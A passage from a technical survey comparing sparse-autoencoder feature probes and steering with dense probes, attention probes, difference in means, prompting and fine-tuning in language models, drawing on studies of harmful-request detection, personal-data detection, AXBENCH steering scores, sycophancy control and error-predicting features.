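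3. Fit a logistic regression to those k strengths, with an L1 penalty on the weights, which sets many of them to exactly zero.

Suppose a feature for loans averages 0.9 on finance texts and 0.1 on other texts. A feature for annual-report headings averages 0.7 and 0.2, and one for semicolons averages 0.5 and 0.4. The differences are 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1, so k = 1 keeps only the loans feature and k = 2 adds the headings feature. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) point out in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* that this ranking does not account for differences in scale between features. A feature that averages 21 on finance texts and 19 on others would outrank the loans feature even if it separates the two groups badly.

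A dense probe uses every number in the activation, so it has thousands of weights and can pick up many faint correlates of the label. A probe that uses only 16 SAE features can pick up far fewer. If each feature also stands for a recognisable concept, a person can read the feature descriptions and remove a feature that is only a correlate, such as one for annual-report headings, whereas a dense probe spreads the same correlate over all its weights. Several research groups therefore expected SAE probes to perform better than dense probes when labelled examples were scarce or the test data were unfamiliar.

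### A comparison on 113 datasets

Kantamneni and colleagues collected 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, including easy ones, such as whether a named athlete plays basketball, and ones meant to be hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. They trained probes on the last token's activation at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, the layer where raw-activation probes did best. The SAE probes used 16 or 128 features from Gemma Scope dictionaries of about 16,000, 131,000 and 1 million features.

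The baselines were five methods applied to raw activations. The first was logistic regression with an L2 penalty. The second, PCA regression, reduces the activations to at most 100 principal components and fits a logistic regression to those. The other three were nearest neighbours, which labels a text by the most similar training examples; XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees; and a small neural network. Logistic regression was most often the best of the five, so reducing the activations to principal components first did not usually help.

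With so many candidates, some SAE probe will beat the baselines on some test set by luck. The researchers therefore measured what a practitioner would gain by adding SAE probes to the methods already available. They chose the best baseline by its score on validation data and recorded its AUROC on separate test data. Then they added the SAE probes to the candidates and repeated the procedure. Suppose logistic regression scores 0.90 on validation data and 0.89 on test data, while an SAE probe scores 0.91 and 0.87. The practitioner would pick the SAE probe, which lowers the test AUROC by 0.02.

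With up to 1,024 training examples and balanced classes, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 tasks, and adding SAE probes slightly lowered the average test score. The researchers had expected no gain here, because an SAE discards some information and a dense probe with plenty of data hardly needs help. They then made the tasks harder in four ways:

- **Scarce data:** between 2 and 1,024 training examples.
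- **Unbalanced data:** between 5 and 95 per cent positive examples.
- **Mislabelled data:** up to half of the training labels flipped.
- **Shifted data:** eight tasks with test examples of a different kind, such as translated sentences, or cartoon characters in place of historical figures.

SAE probes did not improve results on average under any of these conditions. With mislabelled or shifted data, validation scores don't reliably predict test scores, so the researchers compared logistic regression directly with a single SAE probe, and logistic regression did better. On Llama 3.1 8B, they repeated every experiment except the one with shifted data and got the same overall result. They also compared eight SAE designs on Gemma 2 2B, from the original ReLU version to Matryoshka SAEs. The newer designs did slightly better, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

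*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary by the study's two lead researchers, reports that SAE probes at first seemed to outperform other methods on some very noisy datasets, when the researchers compared each method's highest test score. That advantage disappeared when they had to choose a method by its validation score, because they could not reliably tell which one to use.

A reader of that summary objected that even a perfect SAE might do worse in this comparison. The best layer for the baselines may not be the layer where the model represents a particular concept most simply. And if a concept is a combination of 200 simpler ones, a probe limited to 128 features cannot use them all, while a dense probe can combine any number of weak signals. One reply accepted the point about layers in principle but predicted that it would make little difference. The study is still strong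 evidence about whether SAE probes make better detectors, but the objection makes it weak evidence about whether SAE features correspond to something real in the model.

### Features that miss cases their labels cover

One of the failures under distribution shift occurred because an SAE feature did not respond to a phrase in French. The task was to decide whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room", and the feature had an automatically written label about mentions of living rooms or parlours. By itself, the feature had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on their French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate the phrase into 15 languages, the feature was most active on the English version and completely inactive on the French one. Its label did not mention that it depended on the language, and not all features do. The Golden Gate Bridge feature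 in Claude 3 Sonnet, for example, was active in several languages.

The researchers also tested whether SAE probes failed under shift because they relied on irrelevant features. For three tasks, they had one language model label the top eight features and another rank the labels by relevance, then removed the least relevant features. Keeping only the most relevant feature raised AUROC on shifted data by 0.024 for "living room" and 0.052 for a second task, but pruning did not help on the third. These gains are small compared with the losses from the shift, so most of the problem lay in the relevant features. The labels were also a poor guide to which features would transfer. The feature ranked last for "living room", whose label described laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight (0.65) on the French sentences.

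A feature's sensitivity is how often it is active when its concept is present, which can't be determined by reading only the texts that activate it. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) introduced a way to measure sensitivity for thousands of features. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 short texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten more like them. Their estimate of the feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. GPT-4.1 mini is not given a label for the feature, so a bad description can't lower the score.

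They applied this to a dictionary of 1 million features for Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 were active on at most half of the new texts, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new texts were fair tests, people compared 62 that had failed to activate a feature with texts that did activate it. They judged 79 per cent of the 62 indistinguishable from the activating texts. Genuine activating texts got the same rating 83 per cent of the time, so the features were missing cases they should have detected.

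Average sensitivity fell from 0.92 to 0.94 in dictionaries with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 in those with 1 million. It also fell with dictionary size in all seven SAE designs tested, including Matryoshka SAEs. Absorption is one likely reason, because a larger dictionary has more specific features that can replace a general one.

Even these figures are probably too favourable. The researchers left out rare features and features that need a long context, which together made up 79 per cent of the features in the largest dictionaries. The new texts also resemble the old ones. If every example of the living-room feature is in English, the language model will write more English sentences, and the feature could score highly even if it fails in French.

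### Detecting harmful intent

Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked for a practical task on which SAEs might have an advantage and chose detecting harmful intent in user requests (Smith, Rajamanoharan et al., March 2025). They trained probes on about 4,000 requests to the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and tested them on 3,850 requests from other collections. These included harmful requests in disguised wording and harmless requests that contained alarming text.

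The dense linear probe had an AUROC of 1.0 on ordinary test data and about 0.999 on the shifted data. Probes on a single SAE feature were much worse and could not fit the training set. Probes on about 20 features were almost perfect on ordinary test data, but distinctly worse than the dense probe on the shifted data. Training the SAEs further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

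The researchers also trained a dense probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation. It scored only 0.0018 lower than a probe on the original activations on ordinary test data, but 0.048 lower on shifted data. The SAE had therefore discarded information that mattered mainly when the data shifted. With SAEs trained further on chat conversations, the drop on shifted data was still 0.039.

Smith and colleagues consider several explanations for the sparse probes' failure. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would not help a sparse probe. The concept might also be vague and depend on the labellers' judgement, but then it would be surprising that the dense probe generalised so well. The SAE may have distorted the relevant concepts or missed some of them altogether, which better training might fix. Finally, the dictionary may represent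 accidental correlates as cleanly as relevant concepts. Nothing would then steer a sparse probe towards the relevant ones, just as nothing in the finance example's ranking excludes the feature for annual-report headings.

The team suspects a mixture of these causes. The loss on reconstructions is direct evidence that the SAE missed something relevant, and the living-room feature shows that distorted features occur. Accidental correlates probably mattered less in this test, because the team had already used SAE features to find some and remove them from the data. Removing them helped the dense probe too.

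This result was one reason the team gave fundamental research on SAEs a lower priority. They considered it too weak to justify the change by itself, but other groups had reported similar failures in probing, steering and removing knowledge from models. They argued that if SAEs were a large step forward, it should not be so hard to find tasks on which SAEs beat simpler methods. The test covered only one concept in one model, and the dense probe's score of 0.999 left SAE probes almost no room to do better.

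### Are badly learned dictionaries to blame?

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) argues that both the dictionaries and linear probes can fail when familiar concepts appear in a new combination, but that the dictionaries are the main problem.

The earlier example of three concepts in two dimensions shows how this happens to a linear probe. The concepts' directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Suppose we train a probe to detect the first concept on texts that contain the first, the second or both, at varying strengths. The best reading direction is (0.87, 0.5), because it is orthogonal to the second concept's direction, so that concept doesn't affect the reading. A text with only the first concept, at strength 1, gives a reading of 0.87. But if a text contains the first and third concepts, both at strength 1, its activation is (0.5, −0.87),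 which gives a reading of zero, and the probe misses the first concept.

A method given all three directions would avoid this mistake. The activation is the sum of the first and third directions, and no other combination of non-negative strengths reproduces it with a smaller total. In principle, the advantage can be large. With a million concepts of which 100 are present at a time, Barin-Pacela and colleagues estimate that a nonlinear method needs about 920 dimensions to recover them, while a linear one needs about 20,000, which is more than the roughly 4,000 that many models have.

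In experiments on artificial data with known true directions, SAEs also failed on new combinations, mainly because of the directions they had learned. The researchers tested this by replacing the SAE's simple encoder, which computes all the strengths in a single step, with FISTA, an algorithm that searches for the best sparse combination separately for each activation. FISTA did not close the gap when it used the SAE's learned directions, but it recovered the concepts almost perfectly when given the true ones.

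In tests on a real model, Pythia 70M, FISTA with a dictionary learned by an older method was the only unsupervised approach whose outputs gave better probes than raw activations did. On Gemma 2 2B, it beat TopK SAEs on all eight datasets. But the older method also learned poor dictionaries when there were many concepts, so this work identifies the problem but doesn't provide a replacement for SAEs.

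### Using the last token or all of them

The main comparison by Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token's activation. Attention can carry information from earlier tokens to that one, but it may not carry all of it. A detector that uses the whole text has to combine a varying number of activations into one score, which is called pooling.

Suppose that one token in a 200-token text reads 4 along a finance direction and all the others read zero. A probe on the last token gets zero, and averaging over the text gives 0.02. Taking the maximum gives 4. An attention probe learns two directions, q to decide which tokens matter and v to measure the concept:

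score = w₁(v·h₁) + w₂(v·h₂) + …

Each weight wₜ is proportional to e raised to the power q·hₜ, and the weights add up to 1. If q·hₜ is 10 for the finance token and 0 for the others, the finance token's weight is 0.99 and the score is 3.96.

Max-pooling suits SAE features because each has its own meaning and is zero when absent, so the maximum shows whether the feature was active anywhere in the text. Max-pooling makes little sense for raw activations, whose individual numbers have no special meaning. If two tokens have the activations (3, −1) and (−2, 4), taking the larger number in each coordinate gives (3, 4), an activation that neither token had.

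This difference explains part of the disagreement between studies. When Kantamneni and colleagues compared last-token probes, SAE probes beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of tasks. The figure rose to 19.6 per cent when the SAE probes could use max-pooling and the baselines still used the last token, then fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could use attention probes. These percentages match 1, 9 and 4 of the 46 datasets in the paper's detailed results, so the fall depends on only about five tasks. On hate-speech detection, the last-token probe scored 0.72, the best max-pooled SAE probe 0.79 and the attention probe 0.81.

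### Studies in which SAE probes did better

In October 2024, before these negative results, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues reported in *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers* that SAE features were better than raw activations for detecting harmful requests about biological weapons. Their most striking result was on prompts translated into languages such as Korean and Hebrew or converted into other encodings, where the classifier on SAE features had an AUROC of 0.96 and the one on raw activations 0.90. This is the opposite of what happened with the living-room feature. But the SAE classifier could use many features at once, pooled over the whole prompt, and 90 per cent of the SAE's training mix was biology text.

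Raw activations were slightly better than SAE features on prompts written by people. The researchers aren't sure why max-pooling helped only on the synthetic prompts, but they suggest it may have overfitted to them. They also trained a classifier on the residual, the part of each activation that the SAE fails to rebuild, and it did about as well as the features or the raw activations. One explanation they offer is shrinkage, which leaves a little of every feature in the residual. Anthropic asked readers to treat these results as preliminary.

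Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, tested a similar method at OpenAI on a version of GPT-4o. Their SAE had about 512,000 features and, unlike Anthropic's, was trained without data chosen for the tasks. Max-pooled SAE probes with 1,000 features generally beat last-token probes on raw activations at detecting harassment, violence and wrong answers to factual questions. Max-pooling made the raw-activation probes worse. On film reviews, the SAE probes did worse than the last-token probes when labels were scarce, probably because the last token already contained most of the information about sentiment.

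The advantage was less reliable on unfamiliar data. Tillman and Mossing trained probes on English and tested them on other languages, or trained on conversations and tested on other text. In two of the four cases, the SAE probes generalised worse than last-token probes with the same score on familiar data. Tillman and Mossing also did not compare them with an attention probe, the baseline that removed more than half of the SAE probes' wins in Kantamneni and colleagues' test.

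*Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used every feature in the dictionary instead of a selection. It added up each feature's strength over all the tokens in a text, set totals above 1 to 1 and the rest to 0, and fitted a logistic regression to the result. On Gemma 2 models, this usually beat both a last-token probe and a classifier based on word counts. For toxic messages in several languages, the SAE classifier had F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90, compared with 0.80 to 0.85 for the last-token probe.

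Gallifant and colleagues' scores fell by 15 to 20 per cent when they trained on English and tested on another language. Across these transfers, the full set of features gave the highest individual scores, but small sets chosen by difference in means had a higher average and varied less. Kantamneni and colleagues also replaced the strengths of their own max-pooled features with ones and zeros, which made their probes worse. Gallifant and colleagues had no attention probe as a baseline, so part of their features' advantage may come from using every token.

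SAE probes' success in a working product is harder to attribute to weak baselines. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes a detector for names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to the AI agents of Rakuten, a Japanese technology company. The developers could not train on customers' messages for privacy reasons, so they trained the probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones. The probes ran on Llama 3.1 8B alongside the main model and classified each token. SAE probes found more of the personal data than probes on raw activations, including attention probes, and lost less accuracy when moved from synthetic to real messages.

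Goodfire sells interpretability tools and built this detector, so it had an interest in the outcome, though it tried many settings for the attention probes. It reports that SAE probes did not beat raw-activation probes on English-only data. DeBERTa, a smaller language model fine-tuned for the task, matched the SAE probes at finding the exact boundaries of personal data and beat them when a partial match was enough. Goodfire argues for probes on the grounds that one model can run many of them with almost no extra computation. Rakuten deployed the SAE probes.

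| Study | Inputs to the SAE probe | Strongest comparison on raw activations | Data on which SAE probes won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 16 or 128 features, last token or max-pooled | Attention probe | Few tasks |
| Smith and colleagues | 1 to 50 features, max-pooled or at a fixed token | Linear probe | None |
| Bricken, Marcus and colleagues | Many features, max-pooled | Last-token or max-pooled linear probe | Synthetic prompts, especially translated ones |
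| Tillman and Mossing | 1,000 features, max-pooled | Last-token linear probe | Harassment, violence and wrong answers |
| Gallifant and colleagues | All features, summed over tokens | Last-token linear probe | Most safety-related tasks |
| Goodfire | All features, one token at a time | Attention probe | Real messages in English and Japanese |

Goodfire suggests several reasons why its result differs from earlier ones. Its shift from synthetic to real data may have been larger, much of the text was in Japanese, and it classified tokens instead of whole prompts. Its SAE, with 32,768 features, was also smaller relative to the model, which may have reduced feature splitting. This explanation would fit Tian and colleagues' finding that smaller dictionaries have more sensitive features.

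Nobody can yet say which of these differences matters most, because the studies changed many things at once. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, makes this point about the contrast between Kantamneni and colleagues and Gallifant and colleagues, and recommends a study that varies the pooling, feature selection and classifier while keeping the model, layer, data and tuning effort fixed. Until someone runs that study, the sensible default is a linear probe on raw activations, or an attention probe when the evidence could be anywhere in the text. Difference in means is also worth trying, since Wu and colleagues found it among the best detectors in AXBENCH.

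### What helps when labelled examples are scarce

Changing the prompt can help more than changing the features. Tillman and Mossing added a question to the end of each passage, such as whether it contains violence, and trained an ordinary probe on the last token, where the model is about to answer. This prompted probing needed the fewest labels of any method they tested. Under distribution shift, it did at least as well as an unprompted last-token probe in all four cases. It takes more compute than an ordinary probe, which can use activations the model has already computed, because the model has to process the passage again with the question attached.

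In the same study, LAT, which runs PCA on differences between activations, did about as well as prompted probing when there were few labelled examples, but fell behind when there were more. It never beat asking GPT-4o the question and comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Since LAT needs the same question in the prompt, there was little reason to prefer it to the model's own answer.

Negative examples are often plentiful even when positive ones are rare. Tyagi and Heimersheim trained probes to detect spam with 1 to 10 positive examples and either an equal number of negatives or 1,750. For the five best probes, the larger set of negatives raised the AUROC by an average of 0.045. In a similar test of whether Llama 3.3 70B was being dishonest, using 340 negatives raised it by 0.055. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains almost disappeared. Having GPT-4o mini write extra spam messages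 helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Increasing the number tenfold or more made the probes worse, probably because they began to learn the style of the generated text.

Tyagi and Heimersheim also used transcoder features as detectors, which is rare. They could not find public SAEs for their Qwen3 models, so for five models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters they built the sparse probe from 1,024 transcoder features instead. Probes on the larger models generally needed fewer positive examples, but that result combines several types of probe, so it doesn't show whether transcoder features detect spam better or worse than raw activations.

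## Which directions change the model's output in the intended way?

Prompting the model to change its output usually works better than steering with any of the directions described so far. Of these, difference in means steers better than principal components or a probe's weights. Most SAE features that researchers pick by their labels have little effect, but some steer well. Since early 2025, researchers have disagreed about how to find the features that steer well and how much labelled data that takes.

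### Adding a direction and fixing a feature's strength

The simplest way to steer is to add the same vector to the activation at every token,

new h = h + αv,

where α sets the strength. With an SAE, researchers can instead fix a feature's strength at a chosen value s, which they also call clamping. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, use the procedure behind the Golden Gate Bridge demonstration. They run the SAE on the activation, set one feature to s, rebuild the activation from the edited strengths, and add back the part that the SAE had failed to rebuild. Everything else cancels, which leaves

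new h = h + (s − f)d,

where f is the feature's original strength and d is its writing direction.

Suppose we fix a finance feature with direction d at 10. This adds 10d on a token where the feature is inactive and 6d on a token where its strength is already 4, whereas plain addition would add 10d to both. The difference matters most when removing a feature, because fixing it at 0 changes only the tokens on which it is active, while subtracting a constant multiple of d changes every token.

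Strong steering damages the generated text, partly because the model rescales activations before each attention and MLP layer. Suppose an activation has length 100 and we add a vector of length 200 at right angles to it. The sum has length 224, so rescaling it to a standard length shrinks everything in the original activation to 45 per cent of its usual size, including the information about grammar and the user's request. The steered activations may also be unlike any that occurred in training, since ordinary text doesn't express finance strongly at every token, including punctuation.

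Wu and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength made responses follow the user's instruction less well, whichever direction they used. In the earlier layers they tested, the concept appeared more in the responses at first and then less as the strength increased. In the later layers, it mostly kept appearing more. The best strength is therefore a compromise between expressing the concept and following the instruction, and a comparison of steering methods has to choose it fairly for each method.

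### How AXBENCH scores steering

Wu and colleagues built AXBENCH around Neuronpedia's descriptions of SAE features. They sampled 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 2B and two in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. Each concept has 144 training examples. Half are responses to instructions in which GPT-4o mini works in the concept, and the rest are the Gemma model's normal responses.

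For detection, each method scores about 72 new texts per concept. Some are hard negatives, which use a word related to the concept in a different sense, such as "bank" in a text about a river when the concept is finance. For steering, the model responds to ten general instructions per concept at each of 14 steering strengths. A language model then gives each response separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, relating to the instruction, and being fluent.

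The overall score is the harmonic mean of these three scores. A response with scores of 2, 2 and 1 gets 3/(1/2 + 1/2 + 1) = 1.5. One with 2, 2 and 0 gets 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A method therefore can't score well by repeating the concept endlessly or by ignoring it and answering the question. Wu and colleagues chose the best strength for each concept on five of the instructions and reported the score on the other five.

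The PCA direction is the first principal component of the activations on the positive examples. For SAEs, the benchmark tests both the feature whose label supplied the concept and the feature with the highest AUROC on the training examples.

Wu and colleagues' ReFT-r1 learns one direction that both detects a concept and steers the model toward it. During training, it measures every token's activation along the direction, averages the highest readings, and adds the direction, scaled by that average, to the activations. It then adjusts the direction to make the example responses more probable while penalizing the remaining readings. Three kinds of fine-tuning serve as comparisons. Full fine-tuning changes all the model's weights, LoRA learns a small correction to them, and LoReFT learns a small correction to the activations. For the prompting baseline, a language model writes a prompt that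 tells Gemma to include the concept.

The table gives averages over the four layers, except for full fine-tuning, which the researchers ran only on the 2B model and on 20 concepts.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | not tested |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.676 | not tested |
| LoRA | 0.615 | not tested |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.938 |
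| Difference in means | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by label | 0.165 | 0.695 |
| SAE feature chosen by AUROC | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| LAT | 0.127 | 0.712 |
| PCA | 0.105 | 0.652 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

The steering scores are low in absolute terms. A response scores either 0 or at least 1, and SAE steering averaged 0.165, so at most 17 per cent of its responses included the concept, related to the instruction and were fluent enough to score above 0. For prompting, the share was at least 45 per cent. On the 2B model, fine-tuning came close to prompting, and so did ReFT-r1 at the earlier layer. On the 9B model, prompting scored 1.07 and no other method exceeded 0.78.

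### Why the best detectors can steer badly

In AXBENCH, the linear probe was one of the three best methods for detecting concepts but one of the worst for steering. We would expect this, because the direction that best detects a concept can differ from the one that best changes the model's output. Difference in means matched the probe at detection and steered more than twice as well.

Choosing an SAE feature by AUROC instead of by label raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917 but made steering slightly worse. Steering with a feature that reliably responds to a concept evidently does not always make the model write about that concept.

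The benchmark has weaknesses that affect both columns. GPT-4o mini wrote the positive training examples and Gemma wrote the negative ones, so a method that uses these examples could partly learn to tell the two models' styles apart. A classifier using only word counts reached an AUROC of 0.914, which suggests that many of the concepts can be detected from vocabulary alone.

Because the concepts come from SAE labels, each has a matching feature if its label is right. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that Neuronpedia's labels often describe particular words and miss more abstract concepts, and that this explains at least part of the SAEs' poor performance. For the 2B model, they also had to use SAEs trained on the base model, because none existed for the version they steered. They mention that other researchers had found SAEs to be the best option for stopping a model from using regular expressions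 (a notation for text patterns) in its code.

### Choosing features by their effects

The most direct reply to AXBENCH was that its researchers had steered with the wrong features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering -- If You Select the Right Features* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) separates features that respond to a concept in the input from features that make it appear in the output, and identifies the second group with an output score.

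The first step in computing the output score is to multiply the feature's writing direction by the model's final matrix, which turns activations into scores for every token in the vocabulary. This gives the tokens that the feature should promote, such as "loan" and "mortgage". The second step is to run the model with and without strengthening the feature and compare the probability and rank of those tokens. If the most probable of them rises from 0.001 to 0.3 and becomes the model's first choice, the output score is about 0.3. A feature that responds to finance but has little effect on the next token scores close to zero.

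Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, tested this selection on 90 SAEs they had trained on three models. They scored steering as AXBENCH does, using 100 feature descriptions per SAE as the concepts. Keeping only features with high output scores raised the average steering score from 0.133 to 0.233 on Gemma 2 2B, from 0.171 to 0.292 on Qwen2.5 3B, and from 0.142 to 0.255 on Gemma 2 9B.

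Their own measure, the change in token confidence, did better still, with scores of 0.328, 0.399 and 0.289. It is the change in the logarithm of the top token's probability when a feature is strengthened. If that probability goes from 0.2 to 0.5, the change is ln 0.5 − ln 0.2 = 0.92. Features with large changes in either direction are candidates for steering. The calculation doesn't involve any particular concept, so it finds features with a large effect of any kind.

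These gains don't fully answer AXBENCH, which tests whether a method can produce a concept chosen in advance. Selecting features by their effect discards those that don't steer, so it doesn't help a user who wants a concept whose feature has a low output score. Arad and colleagues' case for SAEs likewise accepts that many features are unsuitable for steering, even when their labels are clear. Wang and colleagues also tried several groups of features and kept the best-steering group for each SAE, so part of their improvement may come from choosing after seeing the results.

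*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) tested existing methods that rank sparse autoencoder features and steer with the top k. No method improved consistently as k increased, and beyond a certain point adding features made steering worse.

### Choosing and labelling features with tagged posts

Jørgensen and Hansen kept AXBENCH's scoring but replaced the labels. They used posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, where users tag their questions with topics such as "baseball", and matched features to tags in four steps:

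1. For each post, calculate the share of tokens on which a feature is active, and predict a tag if the share exceeds a threshold.
2. Score each pair of feature and tag with a version of F1 that corrects for how common the tag is.
3. Discard tags that occur fewer than 50 times and features with an output score below 0.001.
4. Keep the 50 best pairs.

They then steered Gemma 2 9B towards each feature's tag. On several forums, the features scored roughly 0.6, about the same as LoRA in AXBENCH. They had developed the procedure on one layer and seven forums, and it also worked on one held-out layer and four held-out forums.

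Removing the output score lowered performance only modestly, which suggests that most of the benefit came from matching features to tags. Even when the researchers kept Neuronpedia's original labels, the features their procedure selected steered better than randomly chosen ones. A feature that tracks a human category well therefore seems more likely to affect the output, although selecting features by AUROC in AXBENCH had brought no such benefit.

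Prompting remained better, and it also scored higher on the Stack Exchange tags than on Neuronpedia's labels, probably because the tags are simpler. LoRA might also have scored higher on the tags, but nobody trained it on them. Its score comes from AXBENCH's original concepts and from other layers, which weakens the comparison.

Choosing features this way also requires a large collection of tagged posts, which removes much of the appeal of SAEs for steering. Anyone with those posts could instead compute a difference in means or train ReFT-r1, and Jørgensen and Hansen did not compare their features with either method on the same tags. They also tuned the strength separately for every feature, trying 20 values on 20 instructions. Wu and colleagues had also tuned the strength for each concept in AXBENCH, with fewer values and half as many instructions, although Jørgensen and Hansen describe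 their tuning as a departure from it.

The features nearly matched prompting at getting the concept into the response, so most of the remaining gap must come from responses that ignored the instruction or read badly. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and think it is less useful in products than in research, where it can confirm that a feature's label is right.

### Does an interpretable SAE steer better?

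Wang and colleagues trained their 90 SAEs to test whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. If they were, researchers could choose an SAE by its interpretability score and skip the steering tests. The SAEs covered five designs and six levels of sparsity on each model. Interpretability was scored by how well a language model's descriptions of the features predicted which texts activate them.

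The rank correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.298. This means that in about 65 per cent of pairs of SAEs, the more interpretable one steered better, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The relationship was clearest in SAEs with about 50 active features per token, where the correlation was 0.54. In those with 320 or more, it was indistinguishable from zero.

When Wang and colleagues kept only the features that steered best in each SAE, the overall correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, which is also indistinguishable from zero. Interpretability scores may therefore help researchers avoid SAEs full of useless features, but not find the SAE whose best features steer best. The study compared average scores for whole SAEs, so it doesn't show whether the more interpretable features within a single SAE steer better than the rest.

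### When steering vectors fail

Difference in means fails on some behaviours too, even with plenty of examples. Braun computed a steering vector for each of 36 behaviours in Llama 2 7B Chat from 250 pairs of activations, then tested it on 500 multiple-choice questions, mainly by measuring how far it shifted the model's preference towards the answer that matched the behaviour. For some behaviours the average shift was small, and on some questions the preference moved away from that answer.

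Steering was more reliable when the differences within matched pairs pointed the same way. For example, suppose a behaviour requires adding (1, 2) on half of the questions and (1, −2) on the other half. The average is (1, 0), which has a cosine similarity of only 0.45 with either change because the second components cancel out.

Braun's second predictor is how well the two groups of activations separate along the steering vector. Braun measured this by dividing the gap between the group averages by the typical standard deviation within a group. In the finance example, the gap along the difference in means is 2 and the standard deviation is 1, so the value is 2. Behaviours with higher values were easier to steer and produced fewer shifts in the wrong direction. Both checks use only the training activations, so a researcher can run them before steering.

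More data would probably not make the difficult behaviours easier to steer, because for most of the 36 behaviours the vector had almost stopped changing by 150 pairs. Changing the training prompts did not help much either. Seven kinds of prompt gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions, but the vectors performed about equally well, and a behaviour that steered badly with one kind of prompt tended to steer badly with the others. Braun concludes that a single direction is too simple a description of these behaviours. The experiment measured only the choice between two answer tokens, so it does not show how the vectors would affect longer responses.

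### Steering sycophancy with many principal components

A method that uses many directions might work better for such behaviours. In *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026) applied this idea to sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the user regardless of the facts. They wanted one setting that would make a model steadily more or less sycophantic.

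The researchers built 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts, each of which states the user's opinion and ends with answer A. In one prompt of each pair, A is the option the user favours, and in the other it is the option the model chooses when nobody has expressed an opinion. They subtracted one prompt's activation from the other's, centred the differences and kept the top 100 or 150 principal components, depending on the model. Because they did not alternate the signs of the differences as LAT does, centring removed the average difference, and the components describe how the pairs vary around it.

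Instead of adding a vector, the method stretches the activation:

new h = μ + β² × (part of h − μ within the components) + β × (the rest of h − μ),

where μ is the average difference between the pairs. Setting β to 1 changes nothing. Setting it to 1.5 multiplies the part within the components by 2.25 and the rest by 1.5, while setting it to 0.5 multiplies them by 0.25 and 0.5.

Across three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three datasets, raising β generally made the models more honest. The rank correlation between β and the share of honest answers averaged 0.92. The correlation was 0.46 for the best alternative, putting example conversations in the prompt, and −0.12 for adding a difference in means, so strengthening that vector often had the opposite of the intended effect. The new method's largest increase in honest answers averaged 13.5 percentage points, compared with 11.7 for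 the example conversations and 8.2 for the difference in means.

The result depends heavily on the exact formula. Changing the exponent in β² to 1.5 reduced the correlation to 0.32, and changing it to 2.5 reduced it to 0.14. With the principal-component part alone, the correlation was −0.21, and at the strongest setting some models gave almost no answers that were either honest or sycophantic. Chen and colleagues do not claim to know why the stretching works. When they checked which words the top ten components promote, they found "reasoning" and "fact" in one direction, but a mixture of agreement words and unrelated programming terms in the other.

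This makes the study reasonable evidence that a large set of principal components can give graded control over one behaviour. It doesn't show that any single component represents sycophancy, and it doesn't contradict the poor result for PCA in AXBENCH, which used only the first component.

### Do features that predict errors cause them?

A feature that is active when a model answers wrongly might reveal the cause of the mistake or only track how hard the question is. *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence* (Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) tested this on eight multiple-choice datasets with Gemma 3 models of 1 and 4 billion parameters. Classifiers using SAE features separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.715.

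The researchers first removed features that depended strongly on irrelevant details, such as the letter of the correct answer, the order of the options or the wording of the template. They then selected 55 features that predicted errors and whose writing directions favoured either the right answer or the strongest wrong one. They edited one feature at a time on the questions where it was most active, by setting it to zero, setting it to its average or strengthening it.

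Of 41,280 edits to the tokens of the questions and options, 35 turned a wrong answer into a right one and 36 did the reverse. The selected features corrected 0.19 per cent of the wrong answers, while randomly chosen active features corrected 0.06 per cent. So the selected features have some influence on the answers, but not nearly enough to explain the errors. The direction of the effect also varied when the researchers reordered the options or reworded the template.

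Nourbakhsh and colleagues also adapted an existing error detector called HalluSAE, which does not remove features that fail the check for irrelevant details. At least 95 per cent of the features it relied on had failed that check. Editing the features it selected shifted the model's preferences about ten times as much as editing the other features, but corrected no more errors. A large effect on the output therefore does not by itself show that a feature is responsible for a mistake. Each edit changed only one feature, so errors may still arise from many features acting together.

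### Can the methods isolate a step in the model's reasoning?

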